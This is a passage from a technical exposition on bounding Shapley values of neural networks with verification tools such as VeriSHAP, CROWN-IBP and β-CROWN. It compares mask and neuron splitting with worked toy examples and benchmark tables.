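With n features, the sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* reports that computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks. Boetius and colleagues cite the stronger result that it is #P-hard for neural networks, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula.

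### From bounds on the value to bounds on φ

VeriSHAP avoids listing the coalitions by handling them in groups. A group fixes some features as on and others as off, and leaves the rest free. The tool runs bound propagation on the corresponding part of the box, where each free entry ranges from 0 to 1, and gets a lower and an upper limit on the contribution for every coalition in the group. It then multiplies each group's limits by the total weight Λ of its coalitions and adds up the results:

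Σ Λ · (lower limit) ≤ φᵢ ≤ Σ Λ · (upper limit).

If a group fixes j features, k of them as on, its total weight is

Λ = 1/((j + 1) · C(j, k)).

Boetius and colleagues prove this by writing Λ as the integral of tᵏ(1 − t)ʲ⁻ᵏ over t from 0 to 1, which can be read as a probability. If t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each feature other than i is then switched on with probability t, the chance of getting a particular coalition S is λ(|S|). Λ is therefore the chance that the k features are on and the other j − k are off. Fixing one feature gives two groups, each with weight ½. Fixing two gives four groups, with weights ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓. VeriSHAP keeps splitting groups to tighten the limits, which become exact when every group holds a single coalition, if not sooner.

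Done this way, each feature needs its own run, because each has its own contribution function. The algorithm that Boetius and colleagues implemented bounds v instead and uses the same bounds for all n features. For each feature, it subtracts the limits on v without that feature from the limits on v with it. Before any splitting there is only one group, whose value lies between some limits L and U, and every feature gets the same bounds:

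L − U ≤ φᵢ ≤ U − L.

The half-range (half the distance between the two limits on φᵢ) therefore starts out equal to the full width of the value bounds. Any slack in L or U loosens both limits on every Shapley value.

### The measurement

The experiment divides the slack in these first value bounds, before any splitting, into two parts. Boetius and colleagues used three networks trained on tables of personal data: Adult (income), Obesity (eating habits and physical condition) and German (credit risk).

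| Network | Features | Coalitions | ReLUs in hidden layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 4,096 | 32 and 32 | 85% |
| Obesity | 16 | 65,536 | 32 and 32 | 95% |
| German | 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 77% |

For each network, they enumerated all coalitions to get the discrete range of v and used a MILP-based verifier to get the continuous range. They compared both ranges with the bounds from CROWN-IBP, the method VeriSHAP normally uses. The value function had a single baseline. They do not state which baseline they used or how many inputs they tested.

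They attribute nearly all of the slack to CROWN-IBP. They call the contribution of the continuous relaxation "marginal" on all three datasets and note that it is barely visible in their bar chart, which scales the bounds by the network's output. They give no numbers for either contribution.

The attribution follows the same order as the chain of gaps defined earlier. The masks become continuous first, while the neurons are still exact, so the first part is the mask relaxation gap. The second part contains everything else: the convex relaxation gap, the slope gap and any loosening from IBP's pre-activation limits. The experiment doesn't separate these, but the German network has only one hidden layer, so its pre-activation limits are exact and all of its CROWN-IBP slack must come from the lines drawn around at most eight neurons. The Adult and Obesity networks have a second hidden layer whose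 limits come from IBP, so tighter limits might remove some of their slack.

A fourth calculation, with binary masks and relaxed neurons, would complete the two-by-two design, but Boetius and colleagues do not report it. Without it, any slack that appears only when both relaxations are present counts as slack from bound propagation. On network B, their design would assign none of CROWN's slack of 0.5 per side to the masks, even though 0.125 of it arises only because the masks and the neurons are relaxed together. So the experiment is good evidence that an exact verifier would gain little from binary masks on these three networks, but a verifier with relaxed neurons might gain more.

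Whether the gap is "marginal" also depends on what it is compared with, here the slack of a fairly loose method. Suppose the mask relaxation gap is 0.01 and CROWN-IBP adds 0.99, so that the mask relaxation causes 1% of the slack. If a better method cut the 0.99 to 0.04, the same gap would be 20% of the slack. A small share of the slack also doesn't prove that the gap is small relative to the discrete range.

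It is unknown whether the ranking holds for other networks. The three networks have at most 64 hidden neurons and 20 features, and the mask relaxation gap can grow with the number of features, as it does for the sum of distances in Sälzer and Lange's proof. An image with 64 patches has too many masks to enumerate, so the ranking can't be checked the same way there. The small gap is plausible for tabular data, where switching a feature from its baseline to its actual value may often move the score steadily in one direction. If every feature did this in every combination, the gap would be zero, as it is for network B.

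### Whether relaxing the masks affects tightness

Boetius and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting no loss. They remark that every operation apart from the network f is linear, and that relaxing the masks therefore does not affect the tightness of linear bound propagation. In support they cite a proposition about linear models. If f(x) = w·x + b, the contribution of feature i is

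Δᵢ(S) = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of zᵢ),

which is the same for every coalition S. Linear bound propagation is exact for linear functions, so it returns this constant, and the Shapley value is exact after one pass.

That proof does not cover networks with ReLUs. For these, the remark is true in a narrow sense, since the masking step adds no slack of its own over the box. But the bounds can still be looser than bounds over the masks alone, as the lower bound for network A is. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the broader reading, since Boetius and colleagues describe the effect of the relaxation as marginal, not absent.

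Network B gives a counterexample for contributions. Feature 1 contributes 0.5 both when m₂ = 0 and when m₂ = 1. At the half-mask m₂ = 0.5, however, moving m₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the contribution is 1. Over the whole box, the contribution ranges from 0.5 to 1. Linear bounds with the best slopes give this same range, so 0.5 ≤ φ₁ ≤ 1. The true φ₁ is 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.5 too high, entirely because the masks were relaxed.

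This is the network whose value has no mask relaxation gap at all. In network A the situation is reversed: the value has a gap of 0.5, but the contribution of feature 1 is

0.5 + m₂ − |m₂ − 0.5|,

which ranges from 0 to 1 over both the masks and the box. A measurement on v, like the one on the three tabular networks, therefore can't tell us how much the relaxation would matter for a tool that bounds contributions directly.

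The proposition also assumes that the tool bounds contributions directly, which the implemented algorithm does not do. For the linear network f(x) = x₁ + x₂ with x = (1, 1) and z = (0, 0), both Shapley values are 1. The coalition value v ranges from 0 to 2, so the algorithm's first bounds on each Shapley value are −2 and 2. These bounds become exact only when v is constant within every group of coalitions. In a linear model where every feature matters, any group with a free feature contains coalitions with different values, so the algorithm has to separate all the coalitions.

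The algorithm can finish early when v is constant over large groups of coalitions. Boetius and colleagues computed Shapley values for an MNIST network's score for the digit 4 on an image of a 2, using 64 patches and a baseline of zero. The first bounds were too loose to be informative, but patterns were visible after 25 seconds, and all the Shapley values were exact after 34 seconds. The algorithm didn't have to evaluate all 2⁶⁴ coalitions because CROWN-IBP detected that v was constant across many of them. Much of this is probably due to the baseline, since most of an MNIST image is black and setting a black patch to zero changes nothing.

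### Slack that exact ranges would leave

Even perfect bounds on the network's output would not give exact Shapley values, because VeriSHAP loses information in the steps that follow.

One such step is averaging over baselines. Since v averages the outputs for the different baselines, Boetius and colleagues average the bounds too. For example, suppose the network f(y) = y has a single feature, with an input of 1 and two baselines, 0 and 2. The output is m for the baseline 0, which ranges from 0 to 1, and 2 − m for the baseline 2, which ranges from 1 to 2. The average of the two intervals is [0.5, 1.5], but v is the average of m and 2 − m, which is 1 for every m. Both intervals are exact, but their average is still too wide by 0.5 on each side because the two outputs reach their upper limits at different masks. Subtracting the limits then gives −1 ≤ φ₁ ≤ 1, whereas the true Shapley value is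 0.

A linear method can avoid the loss in this example by averaging the functions m and 2 − m before looking for the extremes. With ReLUs, this still lets terms cancel between baselines, but each copy of the network adds the slack of its own neurons. The experiment on Adult, Obesity and German couldn't detect averaging slack because it used a single baseline, while VeriSHAP's main tests on tabular data average over 100 baselines. Solving those exactly with MILP would be much harder, because the program would need a separate copy of every neuron that depends on the baseline.

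Subtracting ranges loses information in the same way as x − x does in interval arithmetic. Suppose a tool computes the exact range of network B's values over the masks, separately with and without feature 1. The value is between 0.5 and 1 with the feature, and between 0 and 0.5 without it. Subtracting these ranges gives a contribution between 0 and 1, although the true contribution is 0.5 for both coalitions. The upper limit of 1 comes from subtracting the value at (0, 0) from the value at (1, 1), but these masks also differ in feature 2.

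Grouping adds slack because the tool applies one range to every coalition in a group, whereas a Shapley value is an average. In network A, the contributions of feature 1 are 0 and 1, so their exact range is [0, 1]. If both coalitions are in one group, the limits on φ₁ are also 0 and 1, although φ₁ is the average, 0.5. Whenever the contributions in a group differ, their average lies strictly between the limits.

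The table replaces each approximate step with an exact one, working down from the algorithm's first bounds.

| Source of the limits on φ₁ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP bounds on v, one group | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Exact range of v over the box, one group | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| Exact range of v over the masks, one group | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Exact ranges over the masks with and without feature 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
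| Exact range of the contribution over the masks | [0, 1] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On both networks, knowing v exactly over the masks only halves the initial half-range, from 2 to 1. Most of what remains on the lower side disappears once the tool separates coalitions with feature 1 from those without it. The last 0.5 on each side comes from grouping in network A and from subtraction in network B. Network A's mask relaxation gap affects only the lower bound on v, but it affects both the lower and upper Shapley bounds.

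Bounding contributions directly would avoid the subtraction slack, because a linear method could cancel shared terms between the two copies of the network. Hadad and colleagues do something similar when they run a circuit and its full network side by side. But VeriSHAP could then no longer share one set of bounds among all the features.

### Methods compared after splitting

A tighter method may not be the best choice inside VeriSHAP, because more time spent on each group leaves less time for splitting. Boetius and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN on six tabular networks, with 100 baselines and a 400-second limit, explaining only the first test example of each dataset. Full CROWN ran out of memory on every network on a 48 GB GPU. VeriSHAP processes 4,096 groups at a time by default, so with 100 baselines it bounds about 400,000 copies of the network at once.

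The table gives times in seconds. The "10%" columns show when the half-range fell to 10% of the network's output, and a dash means the tool didn't reach 10% in time.

| Network | 10%: IBP | 10%: CROWN-IBP | 10%: α-CROWN | Exact: IBP | Exact: CROWN-IBP | Exact: α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| Mushroom | 15 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| Default | 92 | 132 | 138 | 92 | 132 | 138 |
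| Auto | 74 | 52 | 68 | 257 | 315 | 317 |
| Steel | – | 86 | 114 | – | – | – |
| Sonar | – | 13 | 16 | – | – | – |

IBP was the fastest way to exact values on all four networks where any method reached them. That makes sense if the tool has to split most groups very finely anyway, since tight bounds on large groups are then of little help. On Steel and Sonar, which have 27 and 60 features, finishing was out of the question and tighter bounds mattered a great deal. These were the half-ranges after 400 seconds, as a percentage of the network's output:

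| Network | CROWN-IBP | α-CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.52% | 1.95% | 17.70% |
| Sonar | 1.13% | 1.37% | 28.77% |

These percentages reflect not only the slack of each method but also the number of splits it completed in the time allowed, the losses from averaging, subtraction and grouping, and the size of the output. According to Boetius and colleagues, α-CROWN gave the tightest bounds on any one group, but it was slower and completed fewer rounds of splitting, so it finished behind CROWN-IBP.

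A larger test used CROWN-IBP on the first ten test examples of each dataset and compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a standard program that enumerates all coalitions. The times are medians in seconds. A dash means the program ran out of GPU memory or reached the 600-second limit.

| Network | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, 10% | VeriSHAP, 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
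| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration was faster wherever it fitted into memory. Where it didn't fit, the number of features did not reliably predict how quickly the bounds tightened. Sonar has the most features and reached 10% first, while three other networks, with 28, 56 and 58 features, never got tight bounds.

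The activation function also affected computation time. On the ReLU version of the Mushroom network, the half-range fell to 0.1% of the output after 24 seconds, and exact values took 25 seconds. With tanh in place of ReLU, the corresponding times were 61 and 670 seconds.

The width of the first bounds predicted how many groups VeriSHAP needed to reach 10% much better than the number of features did. Across the tabular networks, Boetius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, between the largest initial half-range and the number of groups. The initial half-range equals the width of the first bounds on v, so a single pass of CROWN-IBP gives a user some idea of whether a VeriSHAP run is worth starting.

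## Splitting on masks and splitting on neurons

Branch and bound divides the input set into parts, bounds the output on each part, and divides again wherever the bounds are still too loose. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the usual version for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a margin is never negative. The tool starts with a list that contains only the full input set. It takes a part from the list and bounds the margin there. If the lower bound is at least 0, that part is finished. If the upper bound is below 0, every input in the part is a counterexample and the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the part and puts the pieces back on the list. When the list is empty, the tool has proved the property. To bound the output range instead, the tool takes the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over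 all parts.

A masked network can be split on a mask entry or on a neuron. A mask split sets one mask entry to 0 in one part and 1 in the other. A neuron split requires one neuron's pre-activation to be at least 0 in one part, where the neuron is active, and at most 0 in the other, where it is inactive.

### How each split changes the gaps

A mask split removes every point where the chosen entry is strictly between 0 and 1. It removes no real masks, so the mask relaxation gap can shrink but not grow. The split also narrows the pre-activation intervals. If a first-layer neuron has weight w on the chosen entry, its interval becomes |w| shorter in both parts. This may make the neuron stable, and otherwise its triangle becomes smaller. Once every entry is fixed, the part contains a single input, and even IBP is exact.

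A neuron split replaces the neuron's triangle with one of the two straight pieces of the ReLU, so that neuron no longer adds slack. But the two parts of the split together still cover the whole box, including all the half-masks, so the mask relaxation gap does not change. Splitting every unstable neuron can therefore tighten the bounds only as far as the continuous range.

Neither split can loosen the LP bound as long as the pre-activation limits don't get looser. With a fixed slope rule, however, a split can loosen the bound. For example, the pre-activation of the single neuron ReLU(m₁ + 1.5m₂ − 1.3) runs from −1.3 to 1.2. CROWN's adaptive rule chooses slope 0, which gives the exact lower bound, 0. Fixing m₁ at 1 changes the pre-activation range to −0.3 to 1.2, so the rule switches to slope 1 and the lower bound falls to −0.3. The old bound still holds on the new part, so a tool can avoid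 this by keeping whichever bound is tighter.

### The two networks after splitting

Network B needs only one mask split, on m₁. With m₁ = 0, s runs from 0 to 1, so the second neuron is inactive and the output is ReLU(s − 0.5). The upper line for this ReLU is 0.5s, which gives an upper bound of 0.5, and a lower line of slope 0 gives a lower bound of 0. With m₁ = 1, s runs from 1 to 2, so the first neuron is active and the output is s − 0.5 − ReLU(s − 1.5). A lower line of slope 1 for the remaining ReLU gives an upper bound of 1, and its upper line gives a lower bound of 0.5s, which is at least 0.5. The bounds for the two parts, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], are exact, and together they give [0, 1].

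This requires the right slope for each part. Both unstable pre-activations now run from −0.5 to 0.5, which is a tie under the adaptive rule, but the first part needs slope 0 and the second needs slope 1. If the tool always breaks ties with slope 1, the combined range is [−0.5, 1]. If it always uses slope 0, the range is [0, 1.5].

Neuron splits also work on B, but a single split tightens only one bound if the other neuron keeps its old limits. Splitting the first neuron lowers the upper bound to 1 and leaves the lower bound at −0.125. Splitting the second neuron raises the lower bound to 0 and leaves the upper bound at 1.125.

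On network A, splitting the first neuron gives A = s − 0.5 where s is at least 0.5 and A = 0.5 − s where s is at most 0.5. The ranges are [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so the tool recovers the continuous range exactly. No further neuron split can raise the lower bound, because one of the parts still contains the half-mask (0.5, 0), where the true output is 0.

Mask splits do reach a minimum of 0.5. With m₁ = 1, both neurons are stable and the range is [0.5, 1.5], so this case needs no further splits. With m₁ = 0, the minimum is still 0, at m₂ = 0.5, so the tool has to fix m₂ as well. The masks (0, 0) and (0, 1) then both give a minimum of 0.5.

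| Split, with the best slopes | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1.5] | [−0.125, 1.125] |
| First neuron, other limits unchanged | [0, 1.5] | [−0.125, 1] |
| Both neurons | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| m₁ | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| m₁ and m₂ | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] |

### Which gap calls for which split

If the mask relaxation gap prevents a proof about masks, only mask splits can help. Neuron splits may even lead to a wrong conclusion. When an exact verifier that splits neurons checks whether A is always at least 0.25, it will correctly report a counterexample in the box, such as (0.5, 0), but that point isn't a mask. Anyone using such a verifier for masks has to check that its counterexamples contain only zeros and ones.

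If most of the slack is slope gap, it usually makes sense to optimise the slopes before splitting. Optimising them raises CROWN's lower bound on A from −0.5 to 0 without any splits.

Both kinds of split can narrow the convex relaxation gap, so the choice between them depends largely on how many splits each requires. Boetius and colleagues measured the gap on tabular networks. The one for the German credit data has 20 features and 8 ReLUs, so splitting on neurons would produce at most 256 parts, compared with about a million for splitting on masks. The one for the Adult income data has 12 features and 64 ReLUs, so splitting on masks would produce far fewer parts (4,096) than splitting on neurons could.

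Mask splits can also help when the mask relaxation gap is zero, as fixing m₁ does on B.

### Neuron splits in β-CROWN

A neuron split is hard to handle in bound propagation. Requiring s ≤ 0.5 cuts the box along a slanted line, so the remaining region isn't a box. Linear programming can add the inequality as a constraint, but a CROWN pass has no way to include it. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced β-CROWN, which solves this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the bound.

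Take network B with its first neuron fixed as inactive. The output is minus the second neuron's output, and that neuron's upper line gives B ≥ −0.25s. In this part s is at most 0.5, so the bound should be −0.125. But CROWN minimises over the whole box, where s can be 2, and returns −0.5. β-CROWN uses

B ≥ −0.25s + β(s − 0.5), with β ≥ 0.

Inside the part, s − 0.5 is never positive, so the extra term can only lower the right-hand side and the inequality holds for every β ≥ 0. Setting β = 0 gives CROWN's bound of −0.5, while β = 0.25 cancels s and leaves −0.125 at every point of the box.

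In a deeper network, each split neuron has its own β, and the backward pass adds the extra term when it reaches that neuron. The tool optimises these multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as the LP with the split constraints, provided both use the same pre-activation limits. Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can tighten those limits during the search. But when it computes the limits for one layer, it uses only the splits in earlier layers. B's two neurons are in the same layer, so β-CROWN has to split both to get the exact range.

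One of the four resulting parts is empty. The first neuron is inactive only if s ≤ 0.5 and the second is active only if s ≥ 1.5. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ for these constraints, the lower bound is

−(s − 1.5) + β₁(s − 0.5) − β₂(s − 1.5).

If β₁ = 1 + β₂, this equals 1 + β₂ for every s, so increasing β₂ makes it arbitrarily large. A lower bound that grows without limit shows that the part contains no inputs. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty parts, so earlier verifiers built on it needed a linear program to guarantee a final answer.

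β-CROWN with branch and bound verified many more images than better relaxations did without splitting. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' OptC2V verified 436 of 1,000 images and β-CROWN verified 727. Attacks had shown that at most 732 were robust. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite verifier proved 43.4% of the images robust and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust in an average of 21 seconds per image.

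### Cuts from finished parts

Ordinary branch and bound learns nothing from a finished part that it can use elsewhere. BICCOS, a method from Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns each finished part into an extra inequality, or cut, for all the others. Suppose the tool has proved the property wherever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If a₁ and a₃ are the 0/1 variables from the MILP encoding, with 1 for active, the cut is

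a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

In another part where neuron 1 is already inactive, the cut forces neuron 3 to be active without a split. It can also tighten the relaxation where neither neuron's state is fixed, because it rules out fractional values such as a₁ = a₃ = 0.4.

Cuts on fewer neurons are stronger because they exclude more of the possible on/off patterns. A cut on four neurons excludes one in 16 patterns, while a cut on ten excludes one in 1,024. BICCOS therefore scores the neurons that led to a finished part by their influence and tries to drop the ones that weren't needed for the proof. It also collects cuts before the main search by growing many shallow trees, each starting with different splits.

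Earlier verifiers took their cuts from a MILP solver, which may find none in time on a large network. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful cuts during a search and that it consistently verified more problems than the other leading tools, including problems on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks too large for solver-based cuts.

These cuts work better for answering yes-or-no questions than for computing output ranges. A finished part may contain real inputs, which the cut removes because they satisfy the property. The lower bound on what remains can therefore be higher than the network's true minimum. If the tool was proving that the output is at least t, the sound lower bound for the whole set is the smaller of t and the new bound.

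### Splits over sets of pixels

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that handles few-pixel attacks by splitting on which pixels change, while leaving their values continuous. If up to t pixels may change, each part of the split has a set S of pixels and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S. If S has more than l pixels, the tool replaces it with smaller sets, so that every choice of l pixels from S lies within at least one of them. If S has exactly l pixels, the tool makes a new part for each pixel that could be added to S, and raises the level by one.

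The bound for a part extends the top-t bound. To find how far a linear function can fall, the tool adds the l largest decreases within S to the t − l largest among the remaining pixels. In the earlier three-pixel example, the neuron's value is 3.95, the possible decreases are 1.4, 3 and 11.55, and t = 2, so the top-t bound is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In the part where S contains only the first pixel and l = 1, the tool subtracts 1.4 and 11.55 instead, and the bound rises to −9.

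When S has t pixels and l = t, no discrete choices remain to split on, but the pixel values can still vary and the neurons can still be unstable. FocusBranch passes these parts to a MILP solver. A fully split mask never needs this step because it is a single input.

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with the strongest earlier tool, CoVerD using top-t bounds, on 13 networks. They excluded images with a known successful attack and set a 30-minute limit for most problems. The totals below sum their results across the networks.

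| Pixels changed | Problems | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

With five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for CoVerD. Part of the gain comes from bounding many parts at once on a GPU, which CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues attribute the gain on convolutional networks to this batching. With both kinds of split, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 images on one fully connected network, compared with 56 when it could only shrink sets and 49 when it could only add pixels.

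### Choosing the next mask entry

VeriSHAP splits only on masks. This suits Shapley values because the method must compute the total weight of each group of coalitions, and that weight has a simple formula when the group consists of all masks with certain entries fixed. A neuron split would instead group the masks that satisfy some linear inequality, and even counting those masks is #P-hard in general.

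VeriSHAP chooses which entry to split on with a rule called Smears. It runs IBP on the gradient to get an upper bound on how steeply the function can change with each free entry, then splits on the entry with the largest bound. Every free entry ranges from 0 to 1, so steepness is a reasonable measure of how much each could affect the function's value. Boetius and colleagues compared Smears with a fixed order and with strong branching, which tries every possible split and keeps the best. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 400, and a dash means the tool did not finish in time.

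| Network | 10%: fixed order | 10%: Smears | 10%: strong branching | Exact: fixed order | Exact: Smears | Exact: strong branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| Mushroom | 25 | 16 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 77 |
| Default | 111 | 133 | – | 111 | 133 | – |
| Auto | 132 | 52 | – | 289 | 314 | – |
| Steel | – | 87 | – | – | – | – |
| Sonar | – | 13 | – | – | – | – |

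A careful choice matters most when the tool has to stop early. On Auto, Smears reached the 10% mark in less than half the time the fixed order took, but took slightly longer to reach exact values. The order in which VeriSHAP processes the groups has a similar effect. By default, it splits the groups with the largest weight times width first. Splitting the smallest first reduced the time to exact values on Auto from 315 to 190 seconds, but increased the time to the 10% mark from 52 to 190 seconds.

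### Tighter bounds or more parts

The total time is roughly the number of parts multiplied by the time per part. Tighter bounds usually reduce the number of parts but increase the time per part. Wang and colleagues give averages for 100 problems on a CIFAR-10 network, each with a one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate the improvement from each split, while FSB tests the few most promising candidates by running bound propagation on them.

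| Bounding method and split rule | Parts | Seconds | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP, BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Relaxation tighter than the triangle, BaBSR | 12,005 | 382 | 7% |
| CROWN-type bounds without split constraints | 119,523 | 695 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

β-CROWN with BaBSR processed about 5,000 times as many parts per second as the linear program. Some of that is hardware, since the linear programs ran on CPUs and the times for the older methods come from their own authors. The advantage is still hard to make up. Each split doubles the number of parts, so a method that takes 5,000 times as long per part pays off only if it saves about 12 splits on every path through the tree. But speed alone isn't enough, as the third row shows: without the split constraints, a fast method timed out nearly three times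 as often as β-CROWN with BaBSR. The FSB rule is worth its extra work too, since it lowers the number of parts per second by about a fifth but the number of parts by 59%. In VeriSHAP the balance also favoured a middling method, CROWN-IBP, on the two networks too large to finish.

Even so, splitting can produce 2ⁿ parts for n mask entries or 2ᵏ parts for k unstable neurons in the worst case. An example that needs all 2ⁿ parts is the sum of the distances |mᵢ − ½| from Sälzer and Lange's proof. The sum is n/2 at every mask, but in a part with j free entries it falls to (n − j)/2 when those entries are all ½. A tool that splits on mask entries therefore has to fix every entry in every part to prove that the output is at least n/2, however tight its bounds over the box are. For n = 20, that takes 1,048,576 parts. Proving that the output is at least 5 instead of 10 takes only 1,024 parts, because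 each part can leave ten entries free. Lines that only have to hold at the masks would prove the full claim without any splits, because each distance is exactly ½ when its entry is 0 or 1.
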